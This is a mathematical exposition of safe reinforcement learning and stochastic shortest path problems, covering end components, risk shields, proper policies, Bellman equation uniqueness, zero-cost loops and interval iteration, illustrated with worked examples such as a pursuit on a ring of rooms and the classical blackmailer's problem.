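For the other half, consider the state-action pairs that a run under any policy uses infinitely often. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ infinitely often, and this action can lead to $s'$, then with probability one the agent also visits $s'$ infinitely often, because each use has the same positive probability of leading there. The agent has finitely many actions in $s'$, so it uses at least one of them infinitely often. The pairs therefore never lead out of their own set of states. From some time on the run uses no other pairs, and it keeps returning to every state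 in the set, so each state must be reachable from every other through these pairs. The pairs therefore form an end component with probability one. If the run never fails, this end component contains no failure state, so the run has reached a safe one.

The agent can therefore stay safe forever with positive probability only if it can reach a safe end component. When the agent in the corridor has to walk, the goal is the only safe end component, so starting from cell 1, its probability of staying safe forever equals its probability of reaching the goal, 4/7.

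The following procedure finds the states where permanent safety is certain. It starts with all states outside $F$, then repeatedly deletes every action that could lead out of the remaining states and every state that has no actions left, until nothing changes. An agent in any remaining state can stay within the remaining states forever, and by the argument above it ends up in a safe end component. If no states remain, permanent safety has probability 0 from every state. Tkachev and Abate use a similar repeated deletion to find the corresponding set for systems with continuous state spaces and no actions. They also prove that if permanent safety has positive probability from some state, there are states from which its probability is arbitrarily close to 1.

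When there is no safe end component, survival probabilities shrink geometrically. For some positive integer $m$ and some $\rho<1$, every policy survives $m$ steps with probability at most $\rho$, whatever the starting state. Every policy therefore survives $n$ steps with probability at most $\rho^{\lfloor n/m \rfloor}$.

The designer can now treat safety as a reach-avoid task, with a reward of 1 for first entering a safe end component. The best policy's total reward then equals its probability of staying safe forever. For other policies, the total can exceed this probability, because an agent might enter the component, collect the reward, leave and fail.

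### Shields and learned safety values

Yun and colleagues, whose robots were described in the previous section, use the same reduction in continuous control. Their small certified base set corresponds to a safe end component, and a backup policy returns the robot to it. They prove that every policy that keeps this return possible stays safe forever if the dynamics are known and deterministic. Their method finds the best of these policies, but it may miss a better safe policy that visits states from which the backup policy can't return the robot in time.

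Goodall and Belardinelli allow random dynamics. They train a backup policy with a cost of 1 for entering an unsafe state, no matter when this happens, and prove that minimising this cost gives the safest possible policy. A separate task policy proposes actions to earn reward. Before the agent takes a proposed action, a shield computes the probability of ever failing if the agent takes it and then follows the backup policy. If this probability is below a budget $\epsilon_t$, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it follows the backup policy for that step. The budgets add up to at most $\epsilon$ over the infinite run.

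By their theorem, if the backup policy's risk at the start is below $\epsilon$, the shielded agent stays safe forever with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. To see how budgets limit the total risk, let $R_t$ be the backup policy's probability of failing from the state at time $t$, with $R_t=1$ after a failure. Following the backup policy for a step leaves the expected value of $R_t$ unchanged. After a task action that passes the check, the expected value is below $\epsilon_t$. So the expected risk rises by at most $\epsilon_t$ per step, and the probability of ever failing is at most $R_0+\sum_t \epsilon_t$.

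This sum can exceed $\epsilon$, so the theorem as stated needs a stronger condition. Let $\epsilon=0.1$, and suppose that the first step fails with probability 0.09 whatever the agent does. After that, the agent can either wait, which is safe, or dash, which fails with probability 0.04. If the budgets for the first two steps are 0.05 and 0.045, the shield allows one dash, and an agent that dashes has a total failure probability of 0.126. The guarantee holds if $R_0$ and the budgets together add up to at most $\epsilon$. $R_0$ is 0 if the agent starts in a safe end component and the backup policy keeps it there.

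When the shield has to learn the dynamics, it estimates risk only over a finite horizon. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore assume that any risk at or above the budget can be detected within that horizon, as when a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop soon hits it. Slow hazards need a long horizon, since a one-in-a-million chance of failure per step takes about 10,000 steps to add up to a risk of 0.01. In tests that measured safety within finite episodes, the shield with known dynamics met the required safety level in three of four small environments. In the fourth, the agent stayed safe with probability 0.951 against a required 0.96, a gap no larger than the reported error.

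Li and colleagues study agents that don't know in advance which of several tasks they face. The same position can be safe in one task and dangerous in another, so they define the safety value over both the agent's position and its beliefs about the task. Their algorithm learns a discounted version of this value and replaces any action whose estimated value is below $1-\delta$. In simulations of a running robot with a speed limit, it kept violations near zero, while a method that limited the expected cost of violations did not. The threshold doesn't guarantee that the probability of ever failing is at most $\delta$, because even an exact discounted value only gives the probability of surviving a random horizon.

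Both papers criticise constrained MDPs, the standard framework for limiting an expected cost, because they enforce safety only on average. This objection is weaker when the cost is the undiscounted failure penalty. The agent incurs that cost at most once, so limiting its expected value to 0.01 limits the probability of ever failing to 1%. The objection still applies to costs that accumulate with every unsafe step, and to limits that average over starting states, where low risks from some states can offset a high risk from another.

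## Reaching a goal at least cost: the stochastic shortest path problem

The arrival reward gives the same total whether the agent succeeds slowly or quickly. A designer who cares about speed or expense can penalize each step instead. Eaton and Zadeh did this in 1962 for a pursuer that has to catch a randomly moving target in the least expected time. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, who recount this history, report that the problem was later called "first passage" and "transient programming". They named it the stochastic shortest path problem (SSP). *The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Guillot and Stauffer, 2017) lists applications ranging from inventory control to steering a flexible needle through human tissue.

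In a stochastic shortest path (SSP) problem, the goal is an absorbing state where every action costs 0. In any other state $s$, action $a$ costs $c(s,a)$. The agent minimises its expected total cost.

In a pursuit, however, the goal moves. Eaton and Zadeh solved this by defining the state as the pair of positions of the pursuer and the target. Suppose five rooms form a ring. At each step the target moves to one of its two neighbouring rooms with equal probability, while the pursuer, who knows where the target was before the step, moves one room or waits. The pursuer catches the target if both are in the same room after the step, and swapping rooms doesn't count. Of the 25 pairs of positions, the five in which both are in the same room form a fixed goal.

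Because the ring is symmetric, only the distance between the two matters, and this distance is 1 or 2 until the target is caught. The table shows where each action leads. Where it lists two outcomes, each has probability 1/2.

| Distance now | Wait | Approach | Retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | caught, or 2 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | caught, or 2 | 1 or 2 |

Every step costs 1, so the total cost is the number of steps until capture.

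### Proper and improper policies

We call a stationary policy improper if, from some state, it has a positive probability of never reaching the goal. Always waiting is proper, because the target eventually walks into the pursuer's room. Always approaching is improper. It reaches the target from distance 2, in two steps on average, but from distance 1 the pursuer keeps entering the room that the target is just leaving, so the distance stays 1 forever.

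In a finite problem with $n$ states besides the goal, a policy is proper exactly when, from every state, the agent has a positive probability of reaching the goal within $n$ steps. If the agent can reach the goal, it can do so without visiting any state twice, which takes at most $n$ steps. Conversely, let $\rho$ be the highest probability, over all starting states, that the agent has not reached the goal after $n$ steps. If $\rho<1$, the probability that it has not reached the goal after $kn$ steps is at most $\rho^k$, which shrinks to 0 as $k$ grows. For the waiting pursuer, $n=2$ and $\rho=3/4$.

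*Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions* (Bertsekas and Yu, 2013) states the same condition in Markov chain terms, that the goal is the only recurrent state under a proper policy.

### Counting visits

Fix a proper policy and let $Q$ be the matrix of its transition probabilities among the non-goal states. The entry of $Q^t$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that an agent starting in $i$ is in $j$ at time $t$. Adding these up over all times gives the expected number of visits to $j$, counting the start:

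$$N = I + Q + Q^2 + \cdots.$$

The sum converges because each row of $Q^t$ adds up to the probability of not having arrived after $t$ steps, which shrinks geometrically. To compute it, multiply a partial sum by $I-Q$. All terms but two cancel:

$$(I-Q)(I+Q+\cdots+Q^t) = I-Q^{t+1}.$$

The right-hand side tends to $I$, so $N=(I-Q)^{-1}$. If $c$ lists the cost of one step in each state, the expected total costs are $J=Nc$.

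For the waiting pursuer,

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad N=(I-Q)^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad J=N\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4\\6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The pursuer spends two steps on average at each distance, so it needs an average of four steps to catch the target from distance 1 and six from distance 2.

The visit matrix depends only on how the agent moves, so the designer can change the costs without recomputing it. If each step at distance 1 earned 1 instead of costing 1, the totals would be 0 and 2. Under a proper policy, the totals are well defined even with mixed signs because all the visit counts are finite. For the pursuer that always approaches, $Q$ has a 1 in its top left corner, so the number of visits to distance 1 is infinite and $I-Q$ has no inverse.

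### The assumptions and results of 1991

The visit matrix gives the cost of one proper policy. To find the best policy, we also have to compare proper policies with improper ones, whose totals may be infinite, finite or undefined. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis showed in 1991 that the comparison causes no difficulty under the following assumptions.

- The goal is absorbing and free of cost, and at least one stationary policy is proper.
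- Every improper stationary policy has infinite expected cost from at least one starting state.
- In every state the set of available actions is compact (for a set of numbers, closed and bounded). Transition probabilities vary continuously with the action, and the cost is lower semicontinuous, meaning that the cost of a limiting action is never above the limit of the costs leading up to it. Any finite set of actions meets this assumption.

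Eaton and Zadeh had assumed that every step outside the goal has a positive cost, which gives every improper policy infinite cost. The 1991 version also allows negative step costs, as long as every improper policy still has infinite cost. In a deterministic problem, the first two assumptions reduce to the usual shortest-path conditions that every node has a path to the destination and every cycle has positive length.

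With the value of the goal fixed at 0, the Bellman equation for costs is

$$J(s)=\min_a\Big[c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,J(s')\Big].$$

Under the three assumptions, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis prove that:

1. the optimal costs $J^*$ are finite and are the only finite solution of this equation;
2. value iteration converges to $J^*$ from any finite starting guess;
3. a stationary policy is optimal exactly when its actions attain the minimum for $J^*$, and some optimal policy is proper;
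4. policy iteration that starts from a proper policy produces only proper policies, none costlier than the one before, and with finitely many actions it stops at an optimal one.

Policy iteration alternates between computing the costs $J$ of the current policy and switching, in each state, to the action with the lowest immediate cost plus expected $J$ afterwards. Suppose the initial policy is the waiting pursuer's, which costs 4 from distance 1 and 6 from distance 2. At distance 1, waiting gives $1+\tfrac12\cdot 6=4$, approaching gives 5 and retreating gives 6, so the pursuer keeps waiting. At distance 2, approaching gives $1+\tfrac12\cdot 6=4$, while the other two actions give 6, so the pursuer switches to approaching. The new policy costs 2 from either distance. Another round changes nothing, so this policy is optimal.

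### Why the results hold

The proof is short when there are finitely many actions. Write $TJ$ for the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and $T_\mu J$ for the same expression with the actions of policy $\mu$ in place of the minimum. Most of the work is done by one lemma: if some finite $J$ satisfies $T_\mu J\le J$, then $\mu$ is proper. To see why, apply $T_\mu$ repeatedly. Each round preserves the inequality, so after $t$ rounds

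$$J \;\ge\; Q^tJ + \big(c+Qc+\cdots+Q^{t-1}c\big).$$

The bracketed term is the expected cost of $\mu$ over $t$ steps. If $\mu$ were improper, the second assumption would make this cost grow without limit from some state. That is impossible because $J$ is fixed and $Q^tJ$ stays bounded.

Policy iteration that starts from a proper policy therefore produces only proper policies. Suppose $\mu$ is proper with costs $J_\mu$, and let $\mu'$ choose actions that attain the minimum in $TJ_\mu$. Then $T_{\mu'}J_\mu = TJ_\mu \le J_\mu$, so $\mu'$ is also proper, and applying $T_{\mu'}$ repeatedly lowers $J_\mu$ towards $J_{\mu'}$. There are only finitely many stationary policies, so the costs eventually stop falling. When they do, $J_\mu=TJ_\mu$, so $J_\mu$ solves the Bellman equation.

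Suppose there were two solutions, $J$ and $J'$, with minimising policies $\mu$ and $\mu'$. Both policies are proper by the lemma, so $J$ is the cost of $\mu$ and $J'$ is the cost of $\mu'$. Since $J=TJ\le T_{\mu'}J$, applying $T_{\mu'}$ repeatedly gives $J\le J'$. The same argument with the solutions swapped gives $J'\le J$, so they are equal.

To prove that value iteration converges, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis bound the starting guess between two others. The lower one is the solution minus a constant $\delta$ in every non-goal state, and a round of value iteration never lowers it. The upper one is the cost of the optimal policy when every step costs $\delta$ extra, and a round never raises it. Both sequences converge to solutions of the Bellman equation, which has only one solution, so they share the same limit. If $\delta$ is large enough, any starting guess lies between the two and converges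 to that limit as well. No policy of any kind does better than this solution, because any policy's cost over $t$ steps is at least the result of $t$ rounds of value iteration from zero, which converges to the solution.

### When every policy is proper

The results match those for discounted problems, but they hold for a different reason. Discounting makes the Bellman operator $T$ a contraction, which means that each round multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most a fixed factor below 1. In an SSP, $T$ is also a contraction if all stationary policies are proper and we measure distance in the right way. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis credit this result to Veinott and Hoffman.

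The contraction comes from weighting each state by $w(s)$, the largest expected number of steps to the goal from $s$ under any stationary policy, which is finite when every policy is proper. Every action uses up one step, so $\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s')\le w(s)-1$. If two guesses differ by at most $\varepsilon w(s)$ in every state, then after one round they differ by at most $\varepsilon(w(s)-1)$, which is at most $\beta\varepsilon w(s)$ with $\beta=\max_s (w(s)-1)/w(s)<1$. If the pursuer can only wait, $w$ is 4 at distance 1 and 6 at distance 2, so $\beta$ is 5/6. The weights are necessary because the pursuer can't catch the target in one step from distance 2, so raising both values by 1 raises the result there by 1 and the unweighted difference doesn't shrink.

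A single improper policy can destroy the contraction. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis give an example with one state besides the goal, in which the agent can stay at a cost of 1 or leave for the goal at a cost of 2. Then

$$T(x)=\min\{1+x,\;2\}.$$

Staying forever has infinite cost, so the assumptions hold and $x=2$ is the only solution. But one round turns guesses of −100 and −50 into −99 and −49, which are still 50 apart, and no choice of weights changes this. Value iteration from −100 rises by 1 per round and takes 102 rounds to reach 2, while from any guess of 1 or more it takes one round. If staying instead led to the goal with probability 0.1, the operator would be $\min\{1+0.9x,\,2\}$, and every round would shrink the distance between guesses by at least 10%.

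*Stochasticity Is Not the Hard Part* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models teaching a course as a stochastic shortest path problem in which every policy is proper. An attempt to teach a concept costs $T$ and succeeds with a positive probability $p$ that depends on what the student already knows. A failed attempt changes nothing, and the student never forgets, so any order of teaching eventually finishes the course. Teaching one concept until the student learns it takes $1/p$ attempts on average, for an expected cost of $T/p$. Han and colleagues prove that replacing each uncertain attempt with a step that always succeeds and costs $T/p$ changes neither the optimal costs nor the best choices. The result is an ordinary shortest path problem whose nodes are the sets of concepts a student may have mastered. There can be exponentially many of these sets, and finding the best order is still NP-hard.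 In their fitted model of an introductory computer science course with 70,893 recorded interactions, a better order could gain less than 0.2%.

### The blackmailer's problem

Without the third assumption, there may be no optimal stationary policy even when every policy is proper. The blackmailer's problem, which Bertsekas and Yu describe as classical, is an example. At each step, a blackmailer demands an amount $u$, with $0<u\le 1$. The victim pays, and then with probability $u^2$ stops paying for good, which ends the problem. The step cost is $-u$.

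If the blackmailer always demands $u$, the victim pays $1/u^2$ times on average, for an expected total of $u\cdot 1/u^2=1/u$. Always demanding 0.1 brings in 10 on average, and always demanding 0.01 brings in 100. A smaller positive demand always brings in more, but a demand of 0 brings in nothing. The optimal cost is therefore minus infinity, and no stationary policy attains it.

A policy that changes over time does attain it. Let the blackmailer demand 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on. The probability that the victim is still paying after the demand of $1/n$ is

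$$\prod_{k=2}^{n}\Big(1-\frac1{k^2}\Big)=\frac{n+1}{2n},$$

which never falls below 1/2. The expected income is therefore at least half of $\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\cdots$, which is infinite.

The set of demands is not compact because it excludes the limit point 0. Including 0 would satisfy the third assumption but violate the second, since a blackmailer who always demands nothing never reaches the end and has a total cost of 0. Setting a minimum demand of 0.01 satisfies all the assumptions, and the best policy is then to demand 0.01 every time.

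Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis use a variant in which the victim stops with probability $u$ instead of $u^2$. Every stationary policy then earns exactly 1 in total, a cost of −1, so no total is infinite. But the Bellman equation doesn't single out this cost. Every number from −1 downwards solves it, because the blackmailer can make the demand, and with it the chance of ending, arbitrarily small.

### Discounting as a chance of stopping

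The random clock that earlier sections used to interpret discounting also turns any discounted problem into an SSP. Add a cost-free absorbing goal, and let every action lead there with probability $1-\gamma$ after the agent has paid for the step. Multiply all the original transition probabilities by $\gamma$. The agent is still running at time $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$, so the expected cost of step $t$ is $\gamma^t$ times what it was before, exactly as with discounting. If $P$ is the original transition matrix of a policy, its visit matrix is now

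$$(I-\gamma P)^{-1}=I+\gamma P+\gamma^2P^2+\cdots.$$

Every policy is proper in the new problem, because each step ends the run with probability $1-\gamma$ whatever the agent does. Discounted problems therefore belong to the contraction case, which is why they are so well behaved. With $\gamma=0.99$, a run lasts 100 steps on average. Problems with a fixed number of steps can also be written as SSPs by adding the time to the state and sending the agent to the goal when the time is up.

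The conversion also shows that discounting can change the best policy in a task that already has a goal, because the random stop gives the agent a second way to end the task, at no cost. Suppose the agent can stay where it is at a cost of 1 per step or go to the goal at a cost of 20. Without discounting, staying forever has infinite cost, so the agent goes to the goal. With $\gamma=0.9$, staying forever costs only 10, so the agent never goes to the goal.

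### Weaker conditions and a linear program

Guillot and Stauffer study problems with finitely many states and actions and replace the first two assumptions of 1991 with weaker ones. They require that some sequence of possible transitions leads from every state to the goal, and that no transition cycle has negative cost. A transition cycle assigns each action a non-negative amount of use so that the expected flow into every non-goal state equals the flow out. No flow reaches the goal, so the agent could continue this way forever.

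A loop in the graph is not necessarily a transition cycle. For example, if a blackmailer may only demand 1/2, the graph has a loop of cost −1/2, but a quarter of the flow leaves it for the goal on each pass. The total cost is therefore −2, which is finite, and the condition holds.

Both conditions are easy to check. The first holds if a backward search from the goal reaches every state, because choosing uniformly among the available actions is then a proper policy. A linear program can check the second by finding the minimum-cost transition cycle whose amounts add up to 1. The condition fails if such a cycle exists and its cost is negative. The 1991 assumptions are stricter because they require every transition cycle to have a positive cost. Guillot and Stauffer also allow cycles of cost zero, as shortest path problems on ordinary graphs do (the next section covers the complications).

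The optimal policy itself comes from another linear program. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times the agent uses action $a$ in state $s$, added up over one run from each non-goal state. The program is

$$\min_{x\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,x(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a x(s,a)-\sum_{s',a}p(s\mid s',a)\,x(s',a)=1\ \text{ for every } s\neq\text{goal}.$$

Each constraint requires the agent to leave a state once more than it enters it, because one run starts there. In the solution for the ring of five rooms, the agent waits once at distance 1 and approaches three times at distance 2. The total cost is 4, the sum of the optimal costs from the two distances.

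Solving the dual program gives those costs directly. The program maximizes the sum of all $J(s)$ subject to $J(s)\le c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)J(s')$ for every action. In the ring, the solution is $J=2$ at both distances.

Guillot and Stauffer show, by splitting flows, that a policy that is random or depends on the history can't do better than the solution of the program. Any $x$ that satisfies the constraints is a weighted average of the flows of proper stationary policies that choose one action in each state, plus a transition cycle. The transition cycle can't have a negative cost, so removing it doesn't raise the total, and at least one of the policies in the average costs no more than the average does. The argument generalises the way a flow through an ordinary network splits into paths and cycles. Value iteration and policy iteration also converge under these conditions, but value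 iteration should start from costs that are at least the optimal ones, such as those of a known proper policy, and policy iteration should change an action only if the new one is strictly better.

### How fast can an algorithm be?

General linear programming methods solve the SSP in weakly polynomial time, which means that the number of operations grows polynomially with the size of the problem, including the number of digits in the costs and probabilities. A strongly polynomial algorithm would use a number of arithmetic operations that is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions alone. In 2017, Guillot and Stauffer called the question of whether such an algorithm exists for the SSP a major open problem.

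Such algorithms do exist for discounted problems with a fixed discount factor. Graur, Sidford and Tu (2026) made them faster in *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* by repeatedly discarding actions that can't be optimal, but the running times still grow as the discount factor approaches 1. The researchers describe whether such algorithms exist for general linear programs as an outstanding open problem.

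*Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) constructs deterministic discounted problems with at most two actions per state on which policy iteration counts through binary numbers, so the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of states. Replacing discounting with the random stop turns these problems into SSPs in which every policy is proper, and policy iteration takes just as many rounds. A variant that changes only the action with the largest improvement in each round is strongly polynomial on the same deterministic problems.

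Zhong and Ye point out that the strongly polynomial bounds for general discounted problems don't apply when the discount factor is part of the input. A strongly polynomial algorithm for the SSP would also cover that case, because discounting can be treated as a random stop. Whether such an algorithm exists therefore appears to be open as of September 2026.

### Certain arrival first, then cost

Under the 1991 assumptions, a proper policy has a finite cost from every state and an improper one has an infinite cost from some state. Minimising total cost therefore selects the lowest-cost policy among those certain to reach the goal. A policy that always reaches the goal at a cost of a million is preferred to one that reaches it at a cost of 1 in all but one run in a million, if the failed run keeps incurring cost forever.

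The second assumption produces this ranking. In the corridor, with a cost of 1 per step, jumping into the pit had a lower total cost than walking to the goal because the agent incurred no cost once it was in the pit. If every step in the pit also costs 1, jumping has an infinite total cost, but so does walking, since it can end in the pit. No policy in the corridor is proper, and the total no longer distinguishes good policies from bad ones. A later section deals with such dead ends.

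Some authors build the priority of reaching the target into the definition instead of deriving it from the costs. Baier and colleagues define the SSP as optimising the expected total among policies that reach the target with probability one. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) assigns an infinite cost to any run that misses the target, and contrasts this with versions in which such a run scores 0 or keeps its accumulated cost. Under the 1991 assumptions, the probability-one and infinite-cost definitions give the same optimal policies as the plain total, but they can give different ones if the agent can wait at zero cost.

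In a finite problem, a stationary policy that reaches the goal with probability one also reaches it in finite expected time. With infinitely many states, the expected time can be infinite. In a ring of $n$ rooms, a pursuer that waits at distance 1 from the target needs $n-1$ steps on average to meet it. In an endless corridor, the target still walks into the pursuer's room with probability one, but the expected time is infinite. *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas, 2017) therefore requires a proper policy to have a finite expected number of steps as well as a finite cost. When every step costs 1, an agent that is certain to arrive but takes infinitely long on average has the same infinite expected cost as one that never arrives.

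## Loops without reward: several solutions to the Bellman equation

The 1991 results require every improper policy to have infinite cost from some state. This requirement fails when an agent can wait at no cost, because waiting forever is then an improper policy with zero cost. The Bellman equation may then have many solutions, value iteration can stop at a wrong one, and choosing actions greedily can leave the agent waiting forever.

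### One state and two actions

Bertsekas and Yu show the problem with a single state besides the goal. The agent can wait there at a cost of $a$ or leave for the goal at a cost of $b$, so the Bellman equation is

$$J=\min\{a+J,\;b\}.$$

If $a>0$, waiting forever has infinite cost. The only solution is $J=b$, and value iteration reaches it from any guess.

If $a<0$, every wait lowers the total cost, so the optimal cost is minus infinity. No finite number solves the equation, because $J=a+J$ is impossible, and if $J$ were $b$, waiting would give the lower value $a+b$. The value iteration estimate eventually falls by $|a|$ in every round.

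If $a=0$, the equation becomes $J=\min\{J,b\}$, and every number up to $b$ solves it. The optimal cost then depends on the sign of $b$.

Suppose first that leaving costs money, so $b>0$. The agent does best by waiting forever, at a cost of 0. If value iteration starts with an estimate above $b$, the estimate drops to $b$ in one round and stays there. If the estimate starts at $b$ or below, it never changes, so value iteration finds the optimal cost only when it starts at exactly 0. Policy iteration can also fail. If it starts with the policy of leaving, both actions have a value of $b$, so it may stop without switching to waiting.

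If leaving earns money instead, so $b<0$, the optimal cost is $b$. Value iteration reaches it from any initial guess of at least $b$, but a lower guess never changes. Policy iteration can now oscillate. When the current policy is to leave, the two actions tie, so the agent may switch to waiting. Waiting has a cost of 0, so leaving is then better and the agent switches back.

### A loop through two states

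Deleting every action that leaves the agent where it is would fix this example, but free loops can be longer. In an example by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, the agent can go from state A to the goal at a cost of −1 or to state B for free. From B it can only return to A, also for free. The equations are

$$J(A)=\min\{-1,\,J(B)\},\qquad J(B)=J(A).$$

Setting $J(A)=J(B)=\delta$ solves the Bellman equation for any $\delta\le-1$. The optimal cost is −1, which the agent achieves by going to the goal. Circling between A and B costs 0, which is worse, but the Bellman equation has a single solution only if circling has infinite cost.

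When no step has a negative cost and some proper policy is optimal, the equation has only one non-negative solution, and value iteration converges to it from any non-negative guess. The same statement with the signs reversed is false, because in the example no step has a positive cost and the equation has infinitely many solutions, all of them negative.

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis point out that optimal stopping problems have this structure too. The agent incurs a cost only when it stops, and this cost has to be negative to give it a reason to stop.

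### Why arrival rewards have this problem

Reversing the sign turns the loop through A and B into a reachability task with a reward of 1 on arrival. In any such task, a policy that never arrives has a total of 0. Because the only reward comes on arrival, the sum converges for every policy, which was the advantage of the arrival reward, but waiting has no penalty.

In the corridor, the Bellman equation with the pit and the goal fixed at 0 holds exactly when

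$$v(1)\ge\tfrac23v(2)\qquad\text{and}\qquad v(2)\ge\tfrac23+\tfrac13v(1).$$

These inequalities define a region of solutions. The true values, 4/7 and 6/7, are at its lowest corner, as the least-solution property requires, but 0.7 and 0.95 also solve the equation.

Knowing the true values isn't enough to act well. In cell 1, waiting has a value of 4/7, and so does walking ($\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac67=4/7$). They tie in cell 2 as well. An agent that breaks these ties in favour of waiting satisfies the Bellman equation in every state and never reaches the goal.

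Ties can also appear before value iteration has converged. After three rounds starting from zero, the values of cells 1 and 2 are 0.444 and 0.815. Walking is better in cell 1, but in cell 2 both actions give 0.815. If the agent breaks this tie by always waiting, its chance of arriving is 0.

We can break the ties correctly by searching backward from the goal, using only actions that attain the maximum for the true values. We give each state the search reaches an action that can bring the agent one step closer to the goal. The search reaches every state with a positive value, because an optimal stationary policy uses only these actions and has a positive chance of reaching the goal from each such state. Under the resulting policy, the agent also has a positive chance of reaching the goal from each of these states within a fixed number of steps, so with probability 1 it ends up at the goal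 or among states with value 0. If we count the goal as having value 1, the expected value of the agent's state stays the same at every step, so the probability of reaching the goal equals the value of the starting state.

### Optimising only over policies that arrive

When $a=0$ and $b>0$, the lowest cost is 0, but the lowest cost of a policy that reaches the goal is $b$. Bertsekas and Yu write $J^*$ for the optimal cost over all policies and $\hat J$ for the optimal cost over proper policies. If the agent must reach the goal, the relevant cost is $\hat J$.

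Every solution of the Bellman equation is at most $\hat J$, because the comparison in the previous section's uniqueness proof works for any proper policy. Bertsekas and Yu prove that $\hat J$ is a solution, so it is the largest one. They also prove that value iteration converges to $\hat J$ from any guess that is at least $\hat J$ in every state. They assume that $J^*$ is finite, that at least one policy is proper, and that the actions meet the third assumption of 1991.

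Their proof adds a small cost $\delta>0$ to every step outside the goal. Since $J^*$ is finite, no loop has a negative average cost, so the extra cost makes every loop's average positive. Improper policies then have infinite cost, and the 1991 results apply. For example, the only solution of $J=\min\{\delta+J,\,b\}$ is $b$. A proper policy takes a finite number of steps on average, so its extra cost goes to 0 as $\delta$ does, and the optimal cost falls to $\hat J$.

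For arrival rewards, $\hat J$ and $J^*$ are equal whenever a proper policy exists. Bertsekas and Yu prove this for any problem in which $\hat J$ is at most 0 in every state and $J^*$ is finite. The result applies to the corridor if we treat the pit and the goal as one end state, since always walking is then proper.

A fixed $\delta$ can change which policy is best. In the earlier choice between Short and Long, Long succeeds more often but takes more steps. With a cost of $\delta$ per step, it is better only if

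$$\tfrac67-\tfrac{20}{7}\delta>0.8-\delta,$$

which means $\delta<2/65$, or about 0.031. With finitely many states and actions there is always such a threshold, below which the extra cost only breaks ties. The designer rarely knows it in advance.

Bertsekas and Yu therefore propose a version of policy iteration that reduces $\delta$ from round to round. If it starts from a proper policy, all later policies are proper too, and their costs converge to $\hat J$. But if there are infinitely many actions, the policies may converge to a bad one. Suppose the agent chooses a number $u$ between 0 and 1, incurs a cost of $u$, and moves on with probability $\sqrt u$ to a state from which it reaches the goal at a cost of −1. Choosing the same $u>0$ every time gives a total cost of $\sqrt u-1$, which falls toward −1 as $u$ shrinks. At the limit $u=0$, however, the agent never moves on, and its total cost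 is 0.

### Merging loops and eliminating traps

Another repair removes the loops from the model. For a reachability task it has four steps.

1. Make the goal absorbing and find the maximal end components outside it, which are the end components that no larger one contains.
2. Replace each of them with a single state.
3. Keep only the actions that can lead out of the component. If there are none, the agent can't reach the goal from there, and the merged state has value 0.
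4. Solve the smaller problem and translate the policy back. Inside a component, the agent moves to the state where the chosen exit action is available and then takes it.

Merging the states of an end component doesn't change the highest probability of arrival. The agent can move from any state in the component to any other with probability one, and delay doesn't reduce the reward for arrival, so all the states have the same value. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* proves that the highest probability is the same in the original and merged models through a correspondence between their paths. Finding the components takes little computation because, as *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) notes, graph algorithms can do it without calculating with the probabilities.

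In the corridor, merging only deletes the waiting actions. If a robot can move freely between two rooms and each has a risky exit, merging the rooms gives one state with both exits, and the robot chooses the better exit whichever room it is in.

For problems without negative costs, Bertsekas and Yu instead merge every state whose optimal cost is 0 into the goal. They find these states by starting with every state that has a zero-cost action and repeatedly removing those in which every zero-cost action could lead outside the remaining set. With $n$ states besides the goal and $m$ state-action pairs, this takes at most $n$ rounds and on the order of $mn$ operations. The smaller problem satisfies the 1991 assumptions if $J^*$ is finite.

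The two ways of merging give different costs when $a=0$ and $b>0$. Bertsekas and Yu's method makes the waiting state part of the goal and gives a cost of 0, which is correct if the agent may wait forever. Merging the free loop but keeping its exit gives a cost of $b$, which is correct if the agent has to reach the original goal.

For large planning problems, listing all states beforehand may be impossible. A planner can instead search forward from the starting state, giving each new state an optimistic value of 1. It then looks for traps, which are sets of non-goal states that the agent never leaves under the current greedy policy. If a trap has exits, the planner merges its states into one and gives it the value of the best exit. If a trap has no exits, its value is 0. The planner then recomputes the greedy policy and looks for traps again.

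In the corridor, the agent first waits in cell 1, because waiting has a value of 1 and walking only 2/3. After the planner eliminates this trap, the agent walks to cell 2 and waits there. Once the planner eliminates that trap too, the values fall to 4/7 and 6/7. The planner never has to merge loops in parts of the model that the search doesn't visit.

### Bounds from below and above

Once the loops are gone, upper bounds can show how accurate value iteration is. According to Quatmann and Katoen, Haddad and Monmege proposed interval iteration, the second iteration from above in the section on arrival rewards. With waiting removed from the corridor, it gives the following bounds.

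| Round | Cell 1, lower | Cell 1, upper | Cell 2, lower | Cell 2, upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.889 |
| 4 | 0.543 | 0.593 | 0.815 | 0.864 |
| Limit | 0.571 | 0.571 | 0.857 | 0.857 |

If the two bounds differ by less than $2\varepsilon$, their midpoint is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value.

*A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) proves formally that each round preserves the bounds. The two limits agree if every maximal end component of the preprocessed model either has no exit or is trivial.

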